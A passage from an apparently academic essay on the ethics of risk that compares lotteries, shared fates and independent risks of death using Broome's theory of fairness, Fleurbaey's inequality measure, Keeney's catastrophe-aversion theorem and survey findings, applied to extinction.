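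Piller replies that Henning has refuted a view that Broome doesn't hold. According to Piller, the lottery partly satisfies the requirement of fairness, not the loser's claim to the kidney. Distributing chances is one way of treating the patients, and handing over the kidney is another. A coin toss makes the first kind of treatment equal, whether or not a chance does the loser any good. Piller can cite Broome, who wrote in a 1984 paper that a lottery is less than perfectly fair because "the treatment is not perfectly equal", not because some people go without the good.

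This version of the theory is more defensible because Henning's examples don't refute it, but Broome's wording is less clear than Piller's. In 1990 Broome wrote that a lottery goes some way towards fairness only if a chance counts as "a surrogate satisfaction of her claim", which sounds like something the loser receives. Piller takes him to mean only that giving someone a chance is a relevant way of treating them.

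The question of what a losing chance amounts to also arises when one lottery follows another. Le Blevennec (2023), in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*, discusses a case from the philosopher Gerard Vong. Sailors A and B fall into the sea, the ship has one buoy, and B wins a fair draw for it. Before the captain can throw it, C and D fall in as well. If A has used up his claim by losing, the captain should hold a new draw between B, C and D. But A and B would then each have had an overall chance of only ½ × ⅓ = ⅙, compared with ⅓ for C and D, who merely fell in later. Vong would ignore the first draw and give all four sailors a ¼ chance. Broome objects that this disregards B's win, and suggests giving B a ½ chance in the second draw and C and D ¼ each. Everyone's overall chance is then ¼, since A and B each started with a ½ chance of reaching the second draw and would have a ½ chance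 of winning it if they did.

Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, argues from similar sequences that having had a chance is a sort of satisfaction. He thinks we could not otherwise explain why one person's past chance is a reason to give the next chance to somebody else. But Piller's reading allows another explanation. If fairness requires equal treatment over the whole episode, earlier chances must count even if they did the losers no good.

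### Lotteries between unequal claims

When claims differ in strength, Broome suggests a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims have better chances. In Sharadin's formula, from *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, a person's chance of winning is the strength of their claim divided by the total strength of all the claims. If Ann's claim to a donor heart is twice as strong as Bryant's, her chance is 2/(2 + 1) = ⅔ and his is ⅓. For a good that people can share, such as grain, the same fraction gives each person's share.

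To answer the objection that it is fairer to give the heart to Ann, Broome starts with two equally hungry people and one can of food, where an even lottery is fair. If one of them is very slightly less hungry than the other, Broome finds it implausible that fairness leaves him with no chance. Two people's claims are almost never exactly equal in practice, so if lotteries were fair only between exactly equal claims, we would hardly ever have reason to hold one. Broome thinks fairness is too important for such tiny differences to outweigh it.

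Hooker objects that weighted lotteries become absurd when claims are very unequal. Suppose one person needs a dose of medicine to save her life, another needs it to save his little finger, and a life is about a thousand times as important as a finger. A weighted lottery would give him about a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the medicine, and she would die if he won. Hooker sees no justification for taking even that risk. He also thinks that if one person is four times as deserving as another, she should get the good outright rather than an 80% chance of it in a lottery.

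Piller agrees with Hooker about very unequal claims but argues that Broome's theory allows the same conclusion. If we give the good directly to the person with the stronger claim, we deny the other person a chance in proportion to their claim. If we hold a weighted lottery, we risk the less fair outcome in which the weaker claim wins. We have to compare these two losses of fairness, and the comparison changes as the claims become more unequal.

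Piller considers two cases, one with proportionate chances of 51% and 49% and the other with proportionate chances of 90% and 10%. We can illustrate his point with a simple measure. The unfairness of denying the weaker claimant a chance equals the size of that chance, and the extra unfairness of a win for the weaker claimant equals *k* times the difference between the two percentages. Here *k* reflects how much we care about a fair outcome compared with a fair chance, and the table sets it at 2.

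| Proportionate chances | Unfairness of denying the weaker claimant a chance | Expected extra unfairness of holding the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 0.49 | 0.49 × 2 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 × 2 × 0.80 = 0.16 |

On these numbers, the lottery is fairer when the claims are nearly equal, but giving the good to the stronger claimant is fairer when one claim is much stronger. If *k* were 1, the last figure would be 0.08 and the lottery would be fairer in both cases. Broome's theory does not fix the value of *k*, and Piller says we must judge this for ourselves. He thinks that reducing a very small chance to zero is a minor loss, whereas a win for a much weaker claim would be very unfair.

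This answers Hooker's example, but it also means the theory firmly supports lotteries only when claims are close in strength. Broome seems content with that, since he recommends a lottery when fairness is important and the claims are "equal or roughly equal".

Lazenby rejects the trade-off. He accepts that a lottery contributes to fairness, but thinks this contribution is "lexically posterior" to fairness in outcome, meaning that we should consider chances only when the options are equally fair in their outcomes. If two patients have exactly equal claims to a kidney, the hospital should still toss a coin. But if one patient's claim is even slightly stronger, the hospital should give that patient the kidney, because any lottery risks a less fair outcome.

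Broome's example of the slightly less hungry person is a good reply to this. Under Lazenby's rule, a difference that hardly matters takes that person from an even chance to no chance. Someone who accepts this result can keep the rule but will rarely find a use for lotteries outside examples in which the claims are equal by stipulation.

### Measuring the strength of claims

Weighted lotteries also require us to know how strong people's claims are. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood (2014), in *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths*, argue that it is almost impossible to work out the right weights. A patient who will die without a medicine has a stronger claim to it than one who will lose an arm, who has a stronger claim than one who will lose a finger. But nobody can say how many times stronger each claim is than the next. Fairness can't require us to do the impossible,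 they conclude, so it can't require us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength.

Sharadin replies that we need only the relative strengths of claims. If Ann and Amy will both die without the medicine and their claims are equal, each should have a one-half chance, however strong those claims are. He also points out that the objection would apply to goods that people can share. If we can't compare the strengths of two claims to some grain, we can't divide the grain fairly, and any plausible theory of fairness has to let people with stronger claims receive larger shares.

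Sharadin's main answer is that being able to measure claims is a condition for following Broome's principle, not part of the principle itself. He compares it with Bayes's rule for how we should change our confidence in something when we get new evidence. To apply the rule exactly, we must know how confident we were beforehand, and we seldom do. That is a reason to use approximations, but it does not show that the rule is wrong. Sharadin thinks we could treat fairness the same way and use rough rules where we can't measure claims precisely.

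Piller suggests one such rule. He estimates that someone about to lose an arm should have a share of between 75% and 98% against someone about to lose a finger. If we had to hold a lottery between them, we could set the odds by picking a number at random from that range. He doesn't think Broome would recommend a lottery in this case, because the claims are too unequal.

Kirkpatrick and Eastwood also argue that Broome excludes the experts and rules that might help us measure claims. Piller answers that Broome never denied that experts could assess claims. Broome said that an expert who understood fairness would sometimes choose to hold a lottery.

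These replies show that the difficulty of measuring claims does not refute Broome's principle, although the principle remains hard to apply to arms and fingers. The difficulty matters much less for a risk that everyone shares. If everyone's claim to life is equal, as in the case of Ann and Amy, we know without measuring anything that their chances should be equal.

### When nobody gets the good

Sometimes we can meet only everyone's claim or nobody's. Piller says that if the claims are equally strong, the two options are equally fair, although we clearly ought to meet all the claims. Broome's statements, which Piller quotes, support this. In 1984 Broome wrote that if all the candidates get the same amount of a good, "however large or small the amount may be", then "they have been treated with perfect fairness". In 1990 he wrote that this is so even if they each get very little, "or indeed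 none at all". In *Weighing Goods*, which Hooker quotes, he says that it is better for people with equal claims to get more of the good, "But it is no fairer."

We can now apply the theory to the prospects for two people who have equal claims to life.

| Prospect | Equal chances | Equal outcomes | Claims met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain favour | No | No | One |
| One-winner lottery | Yes | No | One |
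| Common fate | Yes | Yes | Both or neither |
| Both certain to die | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Both certain to live | Yes | Yes | Both |

The last three prospects are all perfectly fair and differ only in how far they satisfy people's claims. Common fate is fairer than the one-winner lottery, even though each person's chance is the same in both. Broome's theory ranks them this way because it takes account of equality in outcomes as well as in chances, whereas Diamond's example gave no reason to rank one above the other.

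A catastrophe that kills everyone is therefore not unfair on Broome's theory, provided that everyone had an equal claim to life and an equal chance of survival. The theory implies that the outcome would be less fair if a few people survived. If a rescuer could save one person out of eight billion, doing so would create an inequality between people with equal claims. The rescuer should still do it, for the same reason that the hospital should use the kidney.

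We sometimes use the word "fair" in a sense that makes the death of everyone perfectly fair, strange as that may sound. Piller tells a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, whom the police beat when he joined a human chain during the 1968 student protests at Columbia University. When asked about it, he reportedly said that beating innocent protesters was unjust but not unfair, because everyone got beaten.

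Broome can make a similar distinction. In his later work he leaves rights that act as side-constraints out of his theory of fairness, and suggests that we could regard fairness as one part of justice. If people have a right of this kind not to be killed, someone who kills everybody violates each person's right and commits an injustice, but does not treat anyone unfairly.

The satisfaction requirement also applies. If everyone has a claim to protection from the catastrophe, whoever owed them that protection has left eight billion claims unmet. That is far worse than leaving one unmet, because this requirement allows us to add claims together. Each of the dead also has a non-comparative complaint, because a claim is a duty owed to a particular person.

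## Why a common fate can look fairer than a lottery

On Broome's theory, common fate is fairer than the one-winner lottery because it treats people equally in the outcome as well as in their chances. The ex post view, on which fairness depends on the inequality within each possible outcome, supports the same verdict without a theory of claims, because the lottery is certain to leave one person better off than the other and common fate is certain not to. According to Fleurbaey, Broome preferred common fate in 1991 because each person has the same prospect in both cases but common fate involves less inequality afterwards. McCarthy's *Probability in Ethics* credits the example to the economist Roger Myerson, who published it in 1981.

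Preferring the common fate to the lottery conflicts with the Pareto principle for prospects, which requires society to be indifferent between them if A and B care only about surviving. McCarthy concludes that anyone who values equality has to restrict the Pareto principle. He proposes that one prospect is better than another if it is at least as good for every person, at least as equal in every state, and more equal in some state. By this rule, the common fate is better than the lottery. Broome instead keeps the Pareto principle and counts unfairness to a person as making that person worse off. B is then worse off dying while A lives than dying alongside A, so the two prospects are no longer equally good for B.

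A sceptic may reply that B is dead in both cases and gains nothing if A dies too. This is a serious objection to the idea that equality benefits the person who would otherwise have lost. It is a weaker objection to the preference for common fate, because that preference does not imply that two deaths are better than one. Common fate has a worse outcome than the lottery if the coin lands one way and a better outcome if it lands the other, and the question is how to weigh these two possibilities.

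### Fleurbaey's measure

In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) evaluates such situations by their equally distributed equivalent, the level of well-being that would be exactly as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. Suppose Ann has 4 units of well-being and Bob has 0, and we think this is only as good as both having 1. The equally distributed equivalent is then 1, although the average is 2. The difference is how much well-being, on average, we would give up for equality.

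For a group of *n* people, a common formula for the measure is

*e* = φ⁻¹[(φ(*u*₁) + … + φ(*u*ₙ)) / *n*],

where *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are people's levels of well-being, φ is a function that gives less weight to gains the better off a person already is, and φ⁻¹ reverses it. If φ is the square root, we take the square root of each person's level, average the results, and square the average. With 1 for survival and 0 for death, the possible outcomes for A and B score as follows:

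- Both survive: [(1 + 1)/2]² = 1.
- One survives: [(1 + 0)/2]² = ¼.
- Neither survives: [(0 + 0)/2]² = 0.

We then average over the states. The certain favour and the one-winner lottery always leave one survivor, so both score ¼. Common fate scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

On Fleurbaey's measure, the first survivor adds ¼ and the second adds ¾, because saving the second person also removes the inequality created by saving the first. Under Harsanyi's sum, each survivor adds the same amount. One survivor is still better than none on Fleurbaey's measure, so letting A die to make things equal is never an improvement.

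The score also rises with correlation. If *q* is again the probability that both survive, and each person keeps an even chance, the score is ¼ + ½*q*. Independent risks, with *q* = ¼, score ⅜. Since complete safety scores 1, the loss from the hazard is ¾ if exactly one person is sure to die, ⅝ if the risks are independent, and ½ if both die or neither does. Fleurbaey defends this ranking for hazards with the same expected number of deaths. He finds it especially intuitive that a hazard certain to kill someone is worse than one that may well kill nobody. A perfectly correlated risk has the best chance of killing nobody.

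The formula favours common fate because of its last step, squaring the average of the square roots. Without that step, one survivor would score ½ and two would score 1, so all three prospects would tie at ½. Caring about inequality in outcomes is therefore not enough to favour common fate.

Fleurbaey justifies that step with cases that involve no inequality. Suppose one option is a gamble with even odds that everyone gets 4 or everyone gets 0, and the other gives everyone 1.5 for certain. Each person expects 2 from the gamble and prefers it. But the average of the square roots is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 for the gamble and about 1.22 for the certain option. Ranking the options this way would overrule everyone for the sake of equality, even though both options leave everyone equal. Squaring the average within each outcome, before averaging across outcomes, gives the gamble 2 and the certain option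 1.5, which matches everyone's preference.

Fleurbaey shows that a few conditions lead to this kind of measure. Society's ranking must respect state dominance, follow people's common interest in expected well-being when they are sure to share the same fate, and prefer any riskless change that benefits everyone. To compare two prospects, we can then replace each possible outcome with an equal distribution that is just as good. This turns every prospect into one where everyone shares the same fate, which we can judge as we would judge a risk to one person.

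The measure gives the certain favour and the lottery the same score, ¼, so it misses the difference Diamond cared about. In his 2009 paper, Fleurbaey sets this aside by assuming that people's levels of well-being already include whatever a fair chance is worth. Bardier and colleagues show how to include it explicitly. One of their formulas multiplies the equally distributed equivalent by a factor that is 1 when people have equal prospects and lower when they don't. Using square roots, we find the factor by adding 1 to each person's expected well-being, taking the equally distributed equivalent of the results, and dividing it by their average. For the certain favour, the numbers are 2 and 1, and the factor is about 0.97. The certain favour then scores about 0.243, the lottery 0.25 and common fate 0.5, and this ranking matches both Diamond's preference and Broome's.

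Fleurbaey also suggests counting the time a person spends with good or bad prospects as part of how well their life goes. On this view, the loser of the lottery at least had an even chance for a while, whereas B never has one when the other person is certain to be favoured. A common fate is better still, because even the worst-off person might survive.

It is more troubling that the measure's ranking of options can depend on people whom the risk can't affect. Suppose that Ann can have 2 for certain or an even chance of 4 or 0, while Bob has 2 whatever happens. Ann is indifferent, and if she were alone, the measure would score the two options equally. When Bob is included, the safe option scores 2 and the gamble only about 1.71, because the gamble is certain to make them unequal. Fleurbaey calls the general difficulty "a quite serious challenge" to his approach and to inequality aversion as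 a whole.

In real life, the people a future risk can't affect are those who have already died. If we compare people across generations, a catastrophe that kills everyone alive still leaves an inequality between its victims and earlier people who lived out their lives. Fleurbaey does not find it strange to worry about being worse off than one's ancestors. He also considers leaving past generations out, although the evaluation then depends on when we make it. When we judge whether a risk is fair, leaving them out seems right, since nobody is now dividing chances of survival between the living and the dead.

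### What people would want with full information

Fleurbaey's measure shows how to prefer equal outcomes consistently, but why should outcomes matter more than the prospects people face? Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, begin their answer with the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 decision on whether to recommend routine mammograms for women in their forties. Early diagnosis would greatly help a few of these women, but the tests and follow-ups would do small or moderate harm to many. The Task Force judged that the expected harm slightly outweighed the expected benefit for each woman, and recommended against routine screening. But without screening, some women with undiagnosed breast cancer would end up much worse off.

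Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve imagine two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. She can give both children one of two medicines. The first will leave both with considerably impaired sight, which has a value of 0.8 for each child. The second will give one child excellent sight, worth 1, and leave the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65, with each child equally likely to get the better result. The second medicine has an expected value of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.65 = 0.825 for each child, so a guardian who cared only about Adam would choose it, as would one who cared only about Bill.

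Teresa seems able to tell each child that she did the best she could for him, given what she knew. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve object that she also knows she would choose the equal medicine if she learned which child would be the lucky one. If it were Adam, Bill's guardian would want the equal medicine, and Teresa ought to side with Bill because he would be the worse off. If it were Bill, she ought to side with Adam for the same reason. She should therefore choose the equal medicine now. Their general principle is that if we would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state, we should already rank them that way.

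The argument relies on the claim that Teresa should help the worse-off child when she knows who it is. Someone who simply adds up well-being would disagree, because the unequal medicine produces a total of 1.65 and the equal one 1.6. The argument can also accommodate Diamond's concern. If an equal chance matters for its own sake, and not just as a safeguard against favouritism, Teresa can count it as part of the outcome, as Broome does, and this might even make the unequal medicine the better choice. The choice also depends on whom the decision-maker is acting for. A doctor who acts for one patient may have to go by that patient's expected interest, but Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think the members of the Task Force were also responsible for a just distribution of health.

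Suppose that the risky medicine will give both children excellent sight or leave them both severely impaired, again with even odds. Both guardians would want the risky medicine if Teresa learned that it would work, and the safe one if she learned that it would fail, so they would never disagree. Teresa can't predict which medicine she would choose with full information, so the principle gives her no reason to overrule the guardians, who prefer an expected 0.825 to a certain 0.8. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that their argument "has no bite" when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated.

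The difference is clearest in large populations. If a technology benefited everyone who survived it but gave each of eight billion people an independent one-in-ten chance of death, we would know in advance that about 800 million people would die, though not which ones. Each victim's fully informed guardian would object, while the other guardians would approve. If the same risk were perfectly correlated, so that either everyone died or no one did, either every guardian would object or none would, assuming that everyone had the same amount to gain and lose. Whatever the outcome, no one would have benefited from a risk that killed others.

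Unanimity of this kind does not make the risk acceptable. If the catastrophe was going to happen, all eight billion guardians would rightly object. But none could say that the decision had sacrificed the person in their care for somebody else's sake.

### Two lifeboats

Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2008), in *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity*, ask whether anything matters in a shared danger besides equality of chances and the number of deaths. In one of their examples, four passengers are on a sinking boat with a lifeboat meant for two. The skipper, who will go down with the boat, can draw lots for the two places, so that two passengers live and two die. Or he can let all four board the lifeboat, which will then sink with probability one-half.

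Under either plan, each passenger has an even chance of survival and the expected number of deaths is two. With the square-root measure, drawing lots scores (2/4)² = ¼ and putting everyone in the lifeboat scores ½, as for A and B. Gajdos and colleagues don't insist on that ranking. They say people who think sharing a fate is fairer will choose the crowded lifeboat, people who most want to avoid a catastrophe will draw lots, and people who care about neither will be indifferent.

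Another of their examples has five passengers and holds even the probabilities of each number of deaths fixed. Passengers 1, 2 and 3 can swim, but 4 and 5 can't. Under the first plan, passenger 1 swims for shore and the others take the lifeboat. Under the second, passengers 2 and 3 swim and the others take the lifeboat. The plans give these probabilities for who dies:

| Who dies | Passenger 1 swims | Passengers 2 and 3 swim |
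|---|---|---|
| Nobody | ½ | ½ |
| 1 alone | ¼ | 0 |
| 2 alone | 0 | ⅛ |
| 3 alone | 0 | ⅛ |
| 1, 4 and 5 | 0 | ¼ |
| 2, 4 and 5 | ⅛ | 0 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | ⅛ | 0 |

Under both plans, passengers 1, 4 and 5 each have a ¼ chance of dying, and passengers 2 and 3 each have a ⅛ chance. Both plans also have a ¼ chance of one death and a ¼ chance of three. The square-root measure therefore gives them the same score, 0.70. The plans differ only in who might die alone: passenger 1 under the first, with probability ¼, and passenger 2 or 3 under the second, with probability ⅛ each.

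Gajdos and colleagues think a society that strongly dislikes exposing people to a lonely death can reasonably prefer the first plan, because fewer people face that danger. They object to Fishburn and Straffin's earlier condition, which makes society indifferent between plans that give each person the same chance of death and each number of deaths the same probability. Their own, weaker condition lets society also consider how many others each person might die with, but not who they are.

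### Company and equality

Dying together may seem better because people prefer it, rather than because it is fairer. Gajdos and colleagues start from preferences, saying that people are social and few would choose to die alone. If so, company makes death less bad for the person who dies, and common fate gives A a better prospect than the one-winner lottery. We could then rank common fate higher without caring about equality, just as we would if it offered A a less painful death.

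The five-passenger example supports this reading, because fairness seems to favour the opposite plan. Suppose that dying as one of three is a third as bad as dying alone, and measure each passenger's burden by multiplying the chance of each death by how bad it would be. The first plan then places a burden of ¼ on passenger 1 and 1/24 each on passengers 2 and 3. The second places 1/12 on passenger 1 and ⅛ each on the other two. These burdens total ⅓ under either plan, and passengers 4 and 5 face the same prospects under both, but the second plan divides the burden more equally. Gajdos and colleagues can still favour the first because their illustrative formula gives less weight to further burdens on the same person, which someone who cared about sharing risks fairly would hardly want.

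Preferences about company can also count against a common fate. A parent might much prefer a lottery that is sure to save either parent or child over a coin toss that could kill them both. And if A and B are strangers on different continents who will never know of each other, neither would gain company from a common fate. Broome's reason still applies to the strangers, because the lottery leaves one dead and the other alive, and that inequality doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it.

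The value of dying in company is a weak consideration in the case of extinction. Gajdos and colleagues suggest that it may be better to die with some others than alone, but only if "the number of other individuals who die is not substantial". It is hard to believe that anyone would be consoled by the death of everyone else on Earth. But whatever dying with everyone else is worth, each person has the same chance of it, and nobody is more likely than anyone else to die alone.

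### Sharing out the risk of extinction

The table compares three ways of dividing 800 million expected deaths among eight billion people, with complete safety for reference. The two tests of equality give different results for these divisions. The scores use the square-root measure, without the adjustment for unequal chances.

| Risk | Equal chances | Equal outcomes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million people, named in advance, will die | No | No | 0.81 |
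| Everyone has an independent one-in-ten risk | Yes | No | 0.81 |
| There is a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies | Yes | Yes | 0.90 |
| Nobody is at risk | Yes | Yes | 1 |

In the first two rows, about nine-tenths of people survive, so the score is about 0.9² = 0.81. In the third, there is a 0.9 chance that everyone survives and a 0.1 chance that nobody does, so the score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. A shared risk of extinction passes both tests, and it scores lower than complete safety only because each person is less likely to live.

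Many people would rather accept 800 million deaths than a one-in-ten chance that humanity ends. They may have good reasons, but equality among the people at risk can't be one of them.

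## Objections to mass death that are not about fairness

Someone who would rather accept 800 million deaths than a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies may be objecting to the size of the possible death toll. Economists call this attitude catastrophe aversion. If two risks have the same expected number of deaths, a catastrophe-averse planner prefers the one whose death toll varies less. This preference is about how many people die together, not who bears the danger, and it can conflict with sharing danger equally.

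### Keeney's theorem

In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney set out the conflict between catastrophe aversion and risk equity, a preference for making people's probabilities of death more equal. If people's risks are independent, making them more equal always makes the number of deaths more variable.

Sharing a risk between people can make it more likely both that no one dies and that everyone dies, without changing the expected number of deaths. Suppose A has a 20% chance of dying and B is safe. There is then a 20% chance of one death and an 80% chance of none. If A and B instead each have an independent 10% chance of dying, the chance that both die is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, the chance that exactly one dies is 18%, and the chance that neither dies is 81%. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 in both cases.

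The same thing happens with other numbers. If A and B have independent probabilities of death *p*₁ and *p*₂, both die with probability *p*₁*p*₂. Moving risk from the more exposed person to the less exposed one leaves the sum of the two probabilities unchanged but increases their product. Since the expected number of deaths stays the same, each percentage point added to the chance of two deaths also adds a point to the chance of none and takes two points from the chance of exactly one. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) proves the result for any number of people. If everyone else's risks are independent too, the transfer doesn't affect how many of them die, so only the change for A and B matters.

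Keeney concluded that a planner who judges risks only by the number of deaths, and who always prefers more equal risks, must also prefer an uncertain death toll to a certain one with the same average. Such a planner would rather expose 100 people to independent risks of 1 in 100 than accept the certain death of one unidentified person.

A planner who also cares about people's chances for their own sake can avoid this conclusion. If the planner draws lots to decide which of the 100 people dies, everyone has the same 1% risk and exactly one person dies. This satisfies both risk equity and catastrophe aversion. It doesn't contradict Keeney's theorem, because a draw makes people's risks depend on one another. If one person loses, the other 99 are safe.

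### Correlated risks

Bernard and colleagues extend the analysis to dependent risks. When two people's individual risks are fixed, a higher correlation between their deaths makes it more likely that both die, which widens the spread in the number of deaths. In one of their examples, A dies in four of eight equally likely states of the world and B dies in two. The table shows how the number of deaths depends on whether those states overlap.

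| How the risks are related | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B never die in the same state | 2/8 | 6/8 | 0 |
| The risks are independent | 3/8 | 4/8 | 1/8 |
| B dies only in states where A dies | 4/8 | 2/8 | 2/8 |

Suppose A and B start with independent risks, and we equalize them so that each person dies in three of eight equally likely states. If they die in the same three states, there is a 3/8 chance of two deaths and a 5/8 chance of none, so the spread is much wider than at the start. If they never die in the same state, there is a 6/8 chance of one death and no chance of two, so the spread is narrower than at the start. Equalizing risks can therefore make the distribution of deaths less catastrophic if the correlation falls far enough. If the correlation stays the same or rises, Keeney's conflict returns.

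Some technologies make people's risks both more equal and more correlated. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a better navigation system for cars. It would make accident risks more equal by compensating for differences in driving skill, but also more correlated, because a software bug could cause the system to fail in every car on the same day.

The effect of correlation grows with the size of the population. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% risk of death, so the expected number of deaths is 100. If we count death as 1 and survival as 0, the variance of one person's outcome is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the risks are independent, their variances add up to 1,000 × 0.09 = 90. The standard deviation of the death toll is the square root of this, about 9.5, so the toll will very probably lie between 70 and 130. If the risks are perfectly correlated, the toll is 1,000 times one person's outcome,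 and its standard deviation is 1,000 × √0.09 = 300.

| Who is at risk | Equal chances | Expected deaths | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people named in advance will die | No | 100 | 0 |
| 100 people drawn by lot will die | Yes | 100 | 0 |
| Everyone has an independent 10% risk | Yes | 100 | 9.5 |
| There is a 10% chance that everyone dies | Yes | 100 | 300 |

In a group of this size, a correlation of only 0.01 between any two people's risks raises the standard deviation from 9.5 to about 31.

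With more than two people, a higher chance that everyone dies does not always make a distribution more catastrophic. Bernard and colleagues compare two risks to three people. The first has a 3/5 chance of killing one person and a 2/5 chance of killing all three. The second has a 1/5 chance of killing nobody, a 3/5 chance of killing two people and a 1/5 chance of killing all three. Both have 1.8 expected deaths. The first is more likely to kill everyone, but the second is more likely to kill at least two people, so catastrophe-averse planners could disagree about which is worse. They must agree, however, that for any given individual risks, the most catastrophic distribution is the one that concentrates deaths in the same states. When everyone has the same risk, that distribution is common fate, where either everyone dies or no one does.

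Catastrophe aversion therefore ranks common fate last among ways of dividing a given danger, whereas a preference for equal outcomes ranks it first. On Fleurbaey's square-root measure, saving the second of two people adds more than saving the first. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) describes a formula by Bommier and Zuber on which saving the second can add less. With one choice of its parameter, one survivor counts for 1 and two count for 1.5. The one-winner lottery then scores 1, and common fate scores ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.75. Someone who finds common fate fairer can still think the lottery better overall, but only by giving some other consideration more weight than equality.

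### What people prefer in surveys

Hammerton and colleagues tested Keeney's prediction in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) and found that most people were catastrophe-averse. They asked whether society should sacrifice one unidentified person in a group of 100 to save the other 99, or let all 100 face independent 1-in-100 risks of death. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 100 of the 118 respondents approved of the sacrifice. But when Keller and Sarin later repeated the question, 42 of 53 respondents preferred the independent risks.

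The question tests attitudes to a fairly small spread in the number of deaths. Under the gamble, there is about a 37% chance that nobody dies, a 37% chance that one person does and a 26% chance that two or more do. The chance that all 100 die is negligible. Respondents who chose the certain loss may have wanted to avoid two or three deaths, but they did not have to consider losing the whole group.

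Rheinberger and Treich reviewed 19 sets of results on choices involving human lives. Thirteen showed a preference for the more catastrophic option, three showed catastrophe aversion, and three were mixed. They conclude that most participants, who were mainly American or European, do not want regulators to adopt catastrophe-averse policies for risks to life.

Some of these results may have little to do with the number of deaths. Keller and Sarin asked people to imagine 100 islanders, each with a 15% risk of dying from a disease. A health officer could give everyone a low dose of serum, reducing each person's risk to 10%, or give a double dose to the 50 northerners, reducing their risk to 5% but leaving the southerners at 15%. All but one of the 53 respondents chose to treat everyone. This is technically the more catastrophic option, but only slightly, since the standard deviation of the number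 of deaths is 3.00 under the equal policy and 2.96 under the unequal one. Respondents were much more likely to be objecting to leaving the southerners untreated. When Keller and Sarin asked which option was fairer, people's answers almost perfectly matched their choices.

A survey about the London Underground avoids this problem. Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in one accident would be worse than the same number in separate accidents. 67% thought the separate accidents worse, and 20% thought the single accident worse. But because the total is the same in both cases, the question measures attitudes to deaths happening together rather than to uncertainty about how many people will die.

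The wording of a question can also change which option most people choose. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people, and respondents choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble that would save either everyone or no one. 78% chose the gamble when the question described the results as deaths, but 72% chose the certain option when it described the same results as lives saved. When Druckman later mentioned both deaths and lives saved in the question, 43% chose the certain option.

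Abásolo and Tsuchiya (2019), in *Comparing aversions to outcome inequality and social risk in health and income*, used non-fatal losses. They interviewed 422 people in and around Madrid and Barcelona in July 2012 and analysed 414 valid responses. In the health questions, all 1,000 members of an imaginary community would be seriously ill for two weeks unless the respondent chose an alternative. One alternative made 500 randomly chosen people ill for longer and spared the rest. Another gave a 50% chance that everyone would be ill for longer and a 50% chance that nobody would be ill. The longer illness initially lasted three weeks, and the interviewers extended it to as long as six to see when respondents would switch to the certain two weeks.

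Respondents were more averse to the shared risk than to the inequality in these health questions, but more averse to inequality in similar questions about lost income. The health result is evidence for a dislike of common fate, but not for a dislike of mass death. Everyone would recover fully, and the illnesses would fall in different weeks, so the community was in no danger of ceasing to function.

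Keller and Sarin had found the opposite when they asked students about miners trapped in two mines. The students preferred a risk that both groups shared to one that would certainly leave the groups unequal. Abásolo and Tsuchiya suggest that comparing these options directly makes the inequality stand out, especially when it is between life and death. Their own respondents instead compared each option with a certain loss for everyone. Abásolo and Tsuchiya also suggest that Spain's economic crisis may have made people in 2012 more sensitive to unequal incomes.

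Dread and a lack of control may also explain why people are averse to catastrophes. Itaoka and colleagues found catastrophe aversion in choices about nuclear accidents, whereas Rheinberger found the opposite for road accidents, which are familiar and partly under drivers' control. Some of Rheinberger's respondents said that a planner should be held responsible for many small accidents but attributed rare large ones to chance. People may also become less sensitive to each additional death as the total rises, which would make them underestimate how bad a large catastrophe is.

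Most of these studies concern fewer than 1,000 people, so they provide little evidence about attitudes to extinction. But they do show that we can't assume a strong dislike of correlated deaths is a settled part of ordinary morality.

### Whose complaint it could be

Correlation between people's deaths doesn't change anyone's own odds of dying, so by itself it gives nobody a complaint, even if everyone dislikes catastrophes.

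Standard cost-benefit analysis gives no weight to correlation either. It multiplies the expected number of deaths by a monetary value for preventing one death. The US Environmental Protection Agency was using a value of roughly $8 million when Rheinberger and Treich wrote. At $8 million per death, eliminating the danger to our 1,000 people is worth $800 million whether their risks are independent or perfectly correlated. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wants such analyses to give large catastrophes extra weight, because he thinks losing 200 million people would be much more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200.

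People may care about what happens to others. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. If they each take a different plane, one of them will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, they have a three-quarters chance of all living and a one-quarter chance of all dying. Each person's risk is the same either way, but flying together nearly eliminates the chance that any of them will be left to grieve. The US President and Vice President, by contrast, travel separately because the country would suffer if it lost both.

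In both cases, the reason concerns people who would be left behind. The survivors of a large disaster may have too few doctors or farmers, and they can complain that it has made their lives worse. This complaint could be extremely serious after a catastrophe that killed nine people in ten. But if a risk would kill either everyone or no one, nobody would have to live in a ruined society or grieve for relatives it killed.

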